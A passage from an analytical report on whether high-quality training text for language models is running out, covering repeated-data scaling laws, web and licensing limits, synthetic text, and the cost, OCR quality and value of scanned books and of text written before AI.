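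Epoch AI's list of models has figures up to August 2025. The later figures below come from the developers' own reports: Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
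| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Early 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| LLM-jp-4 (Japan) | October 2026 | About 20 trillion planned for the first phase |

From Llama 3 to Qwen3, the largest training set in the table grew 2.4-fold in a year, exactly the rate in the forecast. At that rate, the largest set would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but no 2026 model in the table was trained on more tokens than Qwen3. Developers may have had trouble finding more good text, or may have found better uses for their computing power than a longer first stage of training. The sizes alone don't distinguish these explanations. The companies with the strongest models don't publish the sizes of their training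 sets, so the largest sets of 2026 could be much bigger than those in the table.

DeepSeek's figures are weak evidence that it had not run out of text. Its corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens, and it trained its larger model on 33 trillion, barely more than one pass. A developer that had run out of text would probably repeat it more often, although the corpus may already include repeated documents.

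### Using the same text more than once

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, worked out what repetition is worth by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They expressed the result as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. For U different tokens and R repeats after the first epoch,

effective data = U + U × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−R/15.39))

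The constant 15.39 comes from fitting the formula to 182 of their runs. By this formula, two epochs are worth 1.97 times the original text, four are worth 3.73 times and sixteen about 10.6 times. No amount of repetition can bring the total above 16.39 times. In one of their largest tests, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher loss than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

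A second constant, 5.31, does the same for model size. Parameters beyond the number best suited to the original text also lose value, and do so faster than repeated tokens. The team therefore advised developers with limited text to increase epochs somewhat faster than parameters.

In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. In practice a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and left such runs out when they fitted the constants. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore counted repeated tokens as fresh and added a penalty to the loss. Its simplest form is

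penalty = P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, and doubling the amount of different text halves it. New text is thus worth more to a developer with a large model and a small collection than the older formula suggests.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the model size and number of epochs given by their formula against those given by the older one, using 500 million unique tokens and the same computing budget for both. The older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.34. A fuller version of their formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which reached 17.73.

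Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. At that average, five epochs are worth three times the original text (one pass at full value and four at half), and ten are worth 5.5 times. Epoch's allowance for repetition therefore still looks reasonable, though the models tested had at most 361 million parameters.

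According to the two newer studies, a larger model should be trained for fewer epochs if the collection stays the same size. In Chai and Xiong's tests with a billion different tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of different text grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. More predictable text also lost its value faster when repeated.

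Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens, or about 2,000 books, and assumed unlimited computing power. They used much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result this approach can reach. If the same were true at 100 trillion tokens, which is 500,000 times as much text as the main experiment used, the gain would be equivalent to adding about 400 trillion tokens. Their projections suggest that the advantage persists in larger collections.

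### What could run out

People who say that text is running out can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

The claim that all text is running out is the easiest to dismiss, because Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens equal only about 7% of the estimated indexed web and about 1% of the whole web. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that messaging apps and closed platforms such as Facebook each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. They doubt that developers will use much of this text, because doing so would violate people's privacy, much of the text is poor, and competing companies control it. Adding all of it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half.

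Good text is scarcer. If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are usable, it holds 13 trillion to 52 trillion usable tokens. The largest training sets in the table fall within this range, as do the public collections FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, and Essential-Web, with 24 trillion (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 417*). A developer that relies on Common Crawl may therefore already have most of the good text in it. The rest of the indexed web could hold about as much good text or several times more, but the developer would have to crawl it itself.

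The shortage is much worse in some languages and subjects than in others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as acutely scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection leaves roughly 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, which is about a thousand books. The LLM-jp team gathered Japanese text as broadly as possible and put quantity first. Even DeepSeek, with 32 trillion tokens, paid special attention to long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports, and expanded its multilingual collection to capture rare knowledge from different cultures.

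How much unused text a developer has left depends on what it already holds and how fast people write more. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. At 3%, the indexed web gains about 15 trillion tokens a year, of which perhaps 3 trillion are good enough to use, and some of those are AI-generated. A training set growing from 40 trillion to 100 trillion tokens in a year would need 60 trillion more. But all the estimates of the stock of text cover only the internet. A book that nobody has put online is still unused by a developer that has collected every web page.

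Websites can also withdraw permission to collect text that remains online. Many sites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch, and many have terms of service that limit what visitors may do with the content. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text for widely used training sets. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a large public training set, and more than 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

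If 45% of the 100 trillion usable tokens were off limits, the 40-trillion-token training set in the earlier example would outgrow the remaining 55 trillion in about four months instead of a year. This probably overstates the effect so far, because new restrictions don't delete copies that developers already made, and crawlers can ignore robots.txt. Neither robots.txt nor a site's terms determines what the law allows, which differs between countries. The restrictions matter most for new text and for developers that respect them, and losing well-maintained sources such as news sites does more harm than their share of tokens suggests. DeepSeek's description of its V4 models lists data licensed from third parties as well as public web text.

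### Getting by with less new human writing

Developers can also make text. More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used for Trinity Large were synthetic, so the model may have needed only about 9 trillion from other sources. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* divides the synthetic tokens into 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. Models can generate enough text, since OpenAI's alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. But the training runs described earlier showed that generated text works best when it is based on good human writing and mixed with other text.

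Rewriting can also make a fixed collection of human writing last longer. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a system that trains a model to rewrite human-written text faithfully while favouring versions from which the model trained on the rewrites can still learn. This gives the developer more training text but no new facts.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The developer needs tasks and a reliable check, but nobody has to write out the solutions. AlphaZero, a clear early example, learned to play games by playing against itself. With language models, the method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check a proof or run the code. Progress in those fields now depends less on new human text, but a model still needs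 pretraining before it can attempt most tasks, and most prose has no answer that a program can check.

Other substitutes help for a while. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with computer code without hurting its results on language tasks. Epoch calculates that making models larger on a fixed amount of text could bring gains equal to those from about 100 times more computing power before progress levelled off. Paying people to write seems much less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

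### Whether the internet is exhausted

Researchers disagree more about how much a shortage of text would matter than about how much text there is. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* calls data "the true limiting factor", because developers can keep adding computing power. Lovelace and colleagues also consider data the bottleneck, though they accept that raw text is abundant. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the AI Index Report for 2026 describes growing concern among leading researchers about "peak data" and mentions projections that data will run out between 2026 and 2032. Epoch gives the same range, so this is probably Epoch's forecast repeated, not independent support for it.

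Epoch itself expects developers to overcome the shortage, because the shortage will give them a reason to spend much more on synthetic data and more efficient methods. In 2023, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt progress from larger models. Anthropic still scanned books, but a company can want better or more varied text without believing that text is about to run out.

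GeekWeek's statement that developers have exhausted the internet is therefore wrong if it refers to all text, and premature if it refers to all the good text on the indexed web. It is much closer to the truth for the good text in Common Crawl, and for small languages and specialist subjects. SRF was more careful in June, saying that developers had largely exhausted the freely available text, but that is still more than the published figures support. The figures do show why a developer might look offline for particular kinds of text, especially in German regional history or law, where another trillion tokens of ordinary English web pages would be of little use.

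## What scanned books add in quantity and quality

Printed books hold a great deal of text that no web crawl contains. Turning a book into tokens takes several steps, and most of them lose or damage some of the text.

### From paper to tokens

The most detailed public account of the process is Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that three authors brought in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic bought print books in bulk, often used, from distributors and retailers. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF file with page images and machine-readable text, and Anthropic compiled its own catalogue of the collection. At the rate GeekWeek reported, three million books of 300 pages would take 150,000 hours to scan, or a year's work for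 75 scanners running 40 hours a week.

The machine-readable text comes from OCR software, which copies the layout of a page along with its words. Words hyphenated at the ends of lines stay split, and a page number and a chapter title interrupt any sentence that continues onto the next page. Anthropic therefore made a working copy of each book it had selected for training and removed the headers, footers and page numbers. It could also delete duplicate books at this stage.

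Cleaning scanned text takes little computing but is hard to do well. For *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) processed about a million volumes that Google had scanned for Harvard Library in a project that began in 2006. They used a language model to label 235,168 lines of text by type, such as paragraph, heading or page number, and trained a small program to reproduce the labels. Its labels matched the language model's on 71% of test lines. Running the program on 335 million pages took about five days on a single Apple chip. It identified only 7 million page numbers and 4.6 million running heads, so it probably missed most of them, and it classed 13% of all lines as noise or broken text.

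To find duplicates, the Harvard team computed a short fingerprint of each volume from its overlapping seven-character strings and grouped volumes with the same fingerprint. They then threw out matches that were in different languages or differed in length by 15% or more. This left 41,366 redundant volumes, or 3.8% of the collection. Ordering by ISBN keeps a buyer from getting the same edition twice, but a reprint or paperback can have a new ISBN and the same text.

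In the last step, software converts the cleaned text into tokens. Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic also reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". This is puzzling, because a model trained only on the short forms could not learn to write the long ones. Anthropic did not train models on every scanned book, but used two subsets to train two models.

### How much text there is

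Estimates of the amount of text depend heavily on the length assumed for a book. A possible low figure is 130,000 tokens, the length of a modern book of about 97,500 words. A possible high one is about 246,000 tokens, the average for the 983,004 volumes the Harvard team released, which contain 242 billion tokens in total.

| Collection | Books | At 130,000 tokens each | At 246,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
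| German purchases, by the bookseller's guess | 700,000 | 0.09 trillion | 0.17 trillion |
| Worldwide purchases, by the same guess | 3 million | 0.39 trillion | 0.74 trillion |
| All titles in Google's 2010 count | 130 million | 17 trillion | 32 trillion |

The high figure is probably too high for the books in the reported orders, because Harvard's scanned volumes average 392 pages and some are bound periodicals. The count also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The full Harvard collection comes to 248 billion tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser and 312 billion with Mistral's.

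Even the low figure may be too high. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, and the 492,281 books it supplied for a study described below average only 36,800 words. That is about 49,000 tokens by the rule of thumb for English, so three million such books would yield 0.15 trillion tokens. But a national library presumably holds many children's books and pamphlets that a buyer of scholarly non-fiction would skip.

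By the first two estimates, the three million books equal 1% to 2% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3. Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, training on the books for four epochs would be equivalent to training on 1.5 to 2.8 trillion tokens of unrepeated text. All the titles in Google's count would still yield less text than Qwen3's training set, and far less than the indexed web holds.

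Adding the three million books to a training set does little to dilute the AI-generated text in it. If a quarter of a 36-trillion-token set is AI-generated, adding the books once lowers that share only to between 24.5% and 24.7%. Any argument for training on the books therefore has to depend on their content.

### How much of it is new

Developers already have many of these books in digital form. According to the *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies before it began scanning. These included 196,640 from a collection called Books3, at least five million from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. At the two book lengths used above, seven million books would hold 0.9 to 1.7 trillion tokens, more than all the reported purchases would hold.

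The pirated collections overlap, so they contain fewer different books than copies. Judge Alsup listed 22 pirated copies of six of the plaintiffs' books. He also listed nine of the plaintiffs' books among the scans, including the six that Anthropic already had as pirated copies. For those six, the scans supplied a copy that Anthropic had paid for but hardly any new text. The sample is tiny and biased, since authors whose books had been pirated had more reason to sue.

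If developers already held half of the three million books, the purchases would add about 0.2 to 0.4 trillion new tokens. The share they already held is unknown, but it is probably lower for unsold regional histories than for popular novels, because people tend to upload books that others want to read.

*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, quotes an internal remark that the company had "only collected 5% of the world book content" from Anna's Archive, a collection of pirate libraries. The brief doesn't explain the percentage, but 5% of Google's count would be 6.5 million books. If that is roughly right, most printed titles were still missing from one of the largest pirate collections, though many of the missing ones may be of little use for training.

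A large amount of older print is also available without buying anything. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, estimate that they could assemble well over a trillion tokens of historical text, more than all of the reported purchases would yield. Their existing collection includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931, the cutoff for the public domain in the United States. Buyers of books from the 1970s onward want text that such collections leave out.

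### What a million tokens cost

Judge Alsup put Anthropic's spending at "many millions of dollars" for "millions of print books", without giving a price per book. His wording is compatible with anything from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars. The conversion to tokens is simple:

cost per million tokens = cost per book / millions of tokens per book

Every dollar spent on a book therefore adds between $4.07 and $7.69 to the cost of a million tokens. If buying, shipping and scanning a book cost $10 (an assumption for illustration), a million tokens would cost $41 to $77, and the three million books would cost $30 million. At $30 a book, which may be more realistic for scholarly titles, a million tokens would cost $122 to $231. By comparison, Common Crawl's web text is free to download.

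For a large developer, $30 million is affordable. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). At $10 each, that would pay for buying and scanning ten million second-hand books. Under a licence, the publisher can often supply a digital file, which needs no OCR. But Meta found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights it needed, and only one publisher gave it a price.

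The price per token also doesn't reflect the quality of the text. For a developer, a million tokens of badly scanned tables is a poor purchase even at $50, while the same amount of legal commentary that exists nowhere online may be a good purchase at $200.

### What OCR errors cost

Even a low error rate damages many words. Suppose that OCR software reads 99% of characters correctly and that its errors are independent. A five-letter word comes out right with probability

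0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

so a page of 400 words contains about 20 damaged ones. At 98% accuracy, it contains about 38. Tokenisers break unfamiliar strings into more pieces, which makes damaged text longer and more expensive to train on. The model also spends some of its effort learning errors that nobody wants it to reproduce.

Levine and colleagues measured the effect of OCR quality on training while building talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They trained some test models on conventional OCR transcriptions of old texts and others on human transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computation, the raw OCR text gave 30% of the learning efficiency of the human transcriptions, on average over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR text with simple pattern-matching rules raised this to 68%.

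They don't define learning efficiency in detail. If it means that a cleaned OCR token is worth 0.68 of a correct one, the three million books are equivalent to 0.27 to 0.5 trillion correct tokens. That discount is probably too large for the reported orders, because conventional OCR struggles with old typefaces, complicated layouts and worn pages, while most of the books ordered date from 1970 or later and have clear modern type. But law and economics books contain many tables and footnotes, and Cargnelutti and colleagues found that volumes consisting mainly of tables, graphs or sheet music produced nearly unusable text.

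The Harvard collection's average OCR quality score is about 88 out of 100, both by Google's measure and by a separate program's. The team concluded from these scores and from inspecting samples that most volumes have few errors and some have many. Neither score comes from comparing the text with a correct transcription, so an 88 does not mean that 88% of the characters are right.

Results can be much worse in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. OCR completely lost the structure of the text in nearly half of a hand-corrected sample. The collection contains 6.7 billion tokens, or about 2.2 per word, compared with about 1.3 in ordinary English. Polish grammar and spelling explain part of that difference, but a token count can still make a collection look larger than it is.

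The same project trained three models of 47 million to 349 million parameters on this text and compared them with two modern Polish models. All three historical models predicted unseen scanned text better than either modern model. On text from a transcribed source, the larger modern model beat the two smaller historical models and nearly matched the largest. Some of the historical models' advantage on scans may therefore come from having learned the errors that scanning introduces.

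Newer OCR systems use language models that can also read images, and they make fewer mistakes than older ones. However, Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into old texts. These errors are harder to catch than garbled words because the sentences still read normally.

### Models trained only on old print

Levine and colleagues compared old print with web text by training a "modern twin" of talkie, a model with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation that learned from FineWeb instead. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic but considerably worse on knowledge. Removing questions about things that nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap. The team suspects that OCR errors and a different range of subjects explain the rest.

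In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. They began with the Harvard collection and the British Library's digitised books, then added parliamentary debates, court proceedings and scientific papers. Keeping only English text from those years and cleaning it reduced Harvard's 242 billion tokens to 52.7 billion. Most of the loss probably comes from the limits on language and date, so it is a poor guide to how much text an ordinary developer would have to discard. They trained the model for about 2.6 passes over the final collection of 54 billion tokens.

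The team tested the model on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and on choosing a plausible continuation for a passage (HellaSwag). The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
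| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, beat TypewriterLM on two of the three tests, though it has about a fifth as many parameters. The difference on the third was too small to be meaningful. The tests favour models trained on modern English and modern science, so they make old print look like weaker training data than it is. Still, text that no AI wrote, most of it from published books, was not enough to make a strong general model.

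Training on old print doesn't guarantee an advantage even on historical tasks. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models can represent the past. Recent reasoning models answered over 90% of its knowledge and fill-in-the-gap questions correctly, while talkie struggled with the fill-in-the-gap questions. When asked to write passages that might have appeared at a given time, talkie did better than other freely downloadable models and than OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade, perhaps because training on a collection that ends in 1930 doesn't teach a model which of the books came from 1850.

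Books in the reported orders are decades newer, and their language is close to today's. Their facts can still be out of date. A tax guide from 1985 describes repealed rules in the present tense, and without the publication date, the text gives a model no indication that the rules have changed. Later sources in the same training set should correct much of this for well-known subjects, but they are less likely to do so for the obscure subjects that make old books attractive. Keeping the publication year from the catalogue with each book's text would be a sensible precaution.

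### What happens when developers add books

Developers test the value of a source with an ablation, in which they train otherwise similar models with and without it. The largest public ablation for books comes from Norway, where the government wanted evidence to help it set payments to authors. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

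One model trained on a base collection of 40 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports and out-of-copyright books. Another trained on an extended collection of 82 billion words, which added books and newspapers controlled by publishers to the base. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the first went through its collection about three times and the second about twice. The second scored 6.73% higher on average. The extended collection also had more distinct text, including more in other languages, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of the books alone.

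The team then trained the first model for another 10,000 steps on one kind of text at a time. Compared with the model before these extra steps, the average scores changed as follows:

| Text used for the extra training | Billions of words | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books originally written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
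| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers helped about twice as much as non-fiction books, even though they contained fewer words, and adding the non-fiction to the newspapers helped very little more. Some of each gain may simply come from the extra training. Fiction lowered the average score, although it made the model's writing more varied. Because there was less fiction, the same number of training steps would have repeated it more than twice as often as the non-fiction, which may have contributed to the lower score.

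When De la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from random parameters, adding the books and newspapers made very little difference. They suggest that Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more of any kind had little effect, or that its undisclosed training data may have included similar books. A large developer that already holds millions of digital books and trillions of tokens of web text is in much the same position, so the average gain from another three million books may be small. Further training on examples of instructions and good answers also narrowed the gap between the models.

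Meta's internal tests gave a different result for fiction. Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) reports that the company replaced part of its Llama model's training data with books from LibGen and retrained the model. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 4.5% with science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. On SIQA, another standard test, the gains reached 5.5%.

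The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement with the Norwegian study. One of the BoolQ questions asks whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is easier for a model trained on the novels. The difference between 4.5% and 6% may also be noise, because two models trained on the same data can differ by a point or so by chance. The plaintiffs' lawyers played down the benefit in their brief, calling Meta's models only marginally better for the pirated books and pointing out that the company had also built models without LibGen. They had a reason to, since they were arguing that Meta didn't need to pirate books.

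Meta's witnesses put more weight on how books help models use long texts, which neither BoolQ nor SIQA measures. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an expert for the company called books "long but consistent". A book keeps one style and structure for hundreds of pages, so it can teach a model to use information from much earlier in a text. The judge accepted that this helps models handle long prompts and conversations, and that books are generally better written than web pages. More than 629,000 of the Harvard volumes are over 100,000 tokens long, a length few web pages reach. Short questions would not reveal this benefit, so both sets of ablations could understate the value of books.

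Other estimates err in the opposite direction. Jia and Nagaraj took 12,916 books and asked models to fill in a missing name in short passages from them. They estimated that including a book in Books3 improved the results of OpenAI's models by 21% to 23%, and those of several other models by 7% to 9%. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* objects that this is a very narrow definition of performance. A model trained on *The Lightning Thief* can fill in the name Grover in a sentence from the book, but that doesn't make it better at anything else. The test does measure what a developer would gain if its customers asked about particular books, and for an obscure local history, that knowledge may be the main reason to buy the book.

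### Freedom from AI text as a separate benefit

None of these studies isolates the benefit of text being free of AI writing. Books also differ from web pages in length, editing, subject and age, so an ablation that adds books changes all of these at once.

The absence of AI text can explain very little of the gains or losses in these experiments, though, because of when their web text was collected. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, to test whether the books were worth training on, and decided to use them the following spring. If its tests informed that decision, they compared books with web text that contained hardly any AI writing. The Norwegian study used web collections that others had assembled by 2024, when AI-generated text was still much rarer online than it is now. FineWeb, which supplied the text for talkie's twin, consists mainly of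 crawls from before ChatGPT.

A proper test would hold the other qualities constant. Researchers could take a collection of books, have a language model rewrite half of each one chapter by chapter at the same length, and train one model on the originals and another on the partly rewritten set. Both models would learn from long, orderly texts on the same subjects, so any difference between them would come mainly from the AI rewriting. The test would need to measure knowledge of rare facts and variety of style as well as average scores, because AI-generated text seems most likely to reduce those two. A second experiment could train models on web pages from 2021 and from 2026, each with and without the books, to show whether books have become more useful as the web has filled with AI text.

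## How clean old print is, and what else is as clean

A developer that buys old books to avoid AI-generated text relies on their printing date. The date is excellent evidence that no language model wrote the text, but weaker evidence that a person did, because software was producing books long before ChatGPT. The date is equally good evidence for other text of the same age, whether or not it was printed.

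### What a printing date proves

Nobody can revise a page after it is printed, so a copy printed in 1985 contains only text that existed in 1985. OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages during 2019. It offered the stronger GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020 and released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Anything printed before 2019 can therefore contain almost no text from such models.

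A 2022 cutoff adds three years of books whose authors could in principle have used GPT-2 or GPT-3. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) tested 9,923 English e-books released on Amazon from 2020 to 2022. They ran a 1,000-word preview of each through Pangram's detector, and the share with any detected AI text was close to zero. Self-publishing authors can try new tools without anyone's permission, so print from established publishers was probably at least as clean.

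ISBNdb's guarantee is thus very nearly true of the contamination it named, but it would be false as a guarantee of human authorship.

### Books that software compiled

In 1993 an American publisher brought out *Just This Once*, a romance novel that the programmer Scott French produced with software designed to imitate the novelist Jacqueline Susann. It had two print runs totalling 35,000 copies. French reportedly spent eight years on it, so this method was too slow to produce many books.

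Philip M. Parker, a professor at the business school INSEAD, worked on a much larger scale. Writer Beware's *Philip M. Parker* (2009) credits him with more than 200,000 non-fiction titles. According to a New York Times description it quotes, his programs collected public information on a subject, and he used 60 to 70 computers and six or seven programmers to turn it into books, many of about 150 pages. In O'Reilly's *Q&A* (2008), Parker said that his business reports were 90% "computer based", but that medical professionals wrote the health guides and the computer only formatted them and compiled the indexes and glossaries.

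Even if software had written all 200,000 titles, they would be only 0.15% of the 130 million that Google counted in 2010. Their share of second-hand stock must be smaller. Parker told O'Reilly that most of his titles were electronic, and many of the others were printed only when a customer ordered a copy. Dealers rarely own a book that nobody ever ordered. A buyer who uses a list of ISBNs to order missing titles new runs a greater risk, because the order could cause the first copy to be printed.

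The academic publisher Springer Nature has also printed a machine-generated book. According to *Springer Nature publishes its first machine-generated book* (2019), a program called Beta Writer selected research articles on lithium-ion batteries, grouped similar ones into chapters, summarised them, and produced the introductions, table of contents and references. The publisher offered the book in print and as a free e-book, and planned prototypes in other subjects. It left the text unedited to show what the program could do. Chemistry World found that long passages read well, but that a sentence on page 166 contains the words "makes attempting to investigation the properties of polymer electrolytes correctly".

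A buyer of scholarly non-fiction could easily acquire this book, although its subtitle describes it as machine-generated. It would do little harm in a training set. Parker's method, which fills a template with data, is more likely to cause repetition than the loss of rare material seen in model collapse, and developers already look for repeated text.

### Translations, reprints and late printings

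Some old books may be machine translations. Free translation programs existed long before ChatGPT, but for most of that time their output was too clumsy to sell without heavy rewriting, so the most likely cases are self-published books from the last few years before 2022. Their number is uncertain. A machine translation keeps the author's facts and argument but makes the wording more uniform, so it is only partly a machine's work. Amazon's rules, which Reimers and Waldfogel quote, are stricter and treat a translation by an AI tool as AI-generated even after substantial editing.

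Other books reprint text from the web. Books LLC, a Florida company, sold printed compilations of Wikipedia articles, and the German company PediaPress has let people order their own compilations since 2007. Volunteers wrote most of those articles, so the books are clean enough, but a developer that already has Wikipedia would waste money buying them.

Late printings weaken the guarantee, because a catalogue usually records when a publisher first issued an edition, not when a particular copy was printed. A print-on-demand copy of a 2015 title may have been printed in 2025, and the publisher could have revised the file in between. Catalogues also contain mistakes. A check of 400 random Google Books records found that 36% had an error in the author, title, publisher or year, and the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg got 527 results when he searched for "internet" in books supposedly published before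 1950. The date on the copyright page is safer than the one in the database, though in print-on-demand books even that may be the date of the edition. Buying second-hand reduces the risk, since a copy that has been in a shop since 2015 can't be a recent printing.

Of these exceptions, only Parker's catalogue has a usable count. If the others together were five times as numerous as Parker's, all the exceptions would still make up less than 1% of titles. By comparison, a fifth to a third of longer web pages contain AI-generated text. A developer could also easily remove many of the exceptions by searching its own catalogue for the publishers responsible.

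### AI-generated text in new books

Books published after 2022 can't be assumed to be free of AI-generated text. Reimers and Waldfogel tested 48,193 e-books from Amazon's 30 categories. The share with detected AI text rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

The number of new books gives a rough check on the detector. If people kept writing as many books as in 2022, and AI accounts for all the growth since, then in a month with n releases

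AI share = (n − n₂₀₂₂) / n

Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The increase makes up about 67% of the new total, which is close to the share the detector found.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure when they studied full texts. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, they ran Pangram's detector on each passage of 14,419 works of genre fiction, nearly all self-published, from January 2023 to March 2026. It flagged more than a quarter of the passages in 20.0% of the books, a smaller share in 17.1%, and none in 62.9%.

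Some of the middle group are probably false alarms. The detector's reported false-positive rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages, the chance of at least one false flag in a wholly human book would be

1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. False flags on more than a quarter of the passages would be extremely unlikely, so the 20% is the firmer number.

The two studies also sampled different books. Reimers and Waldfogel included every subject, and AI text was especially common in travel and computing. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books with practically no sales, which removes many AI-generated ones, and averaged their figure over more than three years. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines readers' suspicions in reviews of non-fiction, notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. Even so, both studies show that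 a recent self-published e-book is a poor choice for anyone who wants human writing.

Print seems to have changed later. Reimers and Waldfogel found no surge in ISBNs, which fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. But Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a count in which self-published American titles with an ISBN rose by 38.7% in 2025, to more than 3.5 million. The counts evidently use different definitions, so they can't be combined into one series. Books from established publishers are probably much safer, though Hachette cancelled the novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found that it was largely AI-generated.

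Publishers can also offer evidence other than a publication date that their books are human-written. Publishers Weekly (2025) describes Books by People, a British start-up that certifies publishers after analysing texts and reviewing how their editors work. If such certificates prove reliable, they would identify clean text that contains recent knowledge, which text printed before 2022 lacks.

### Protection from data poisoning

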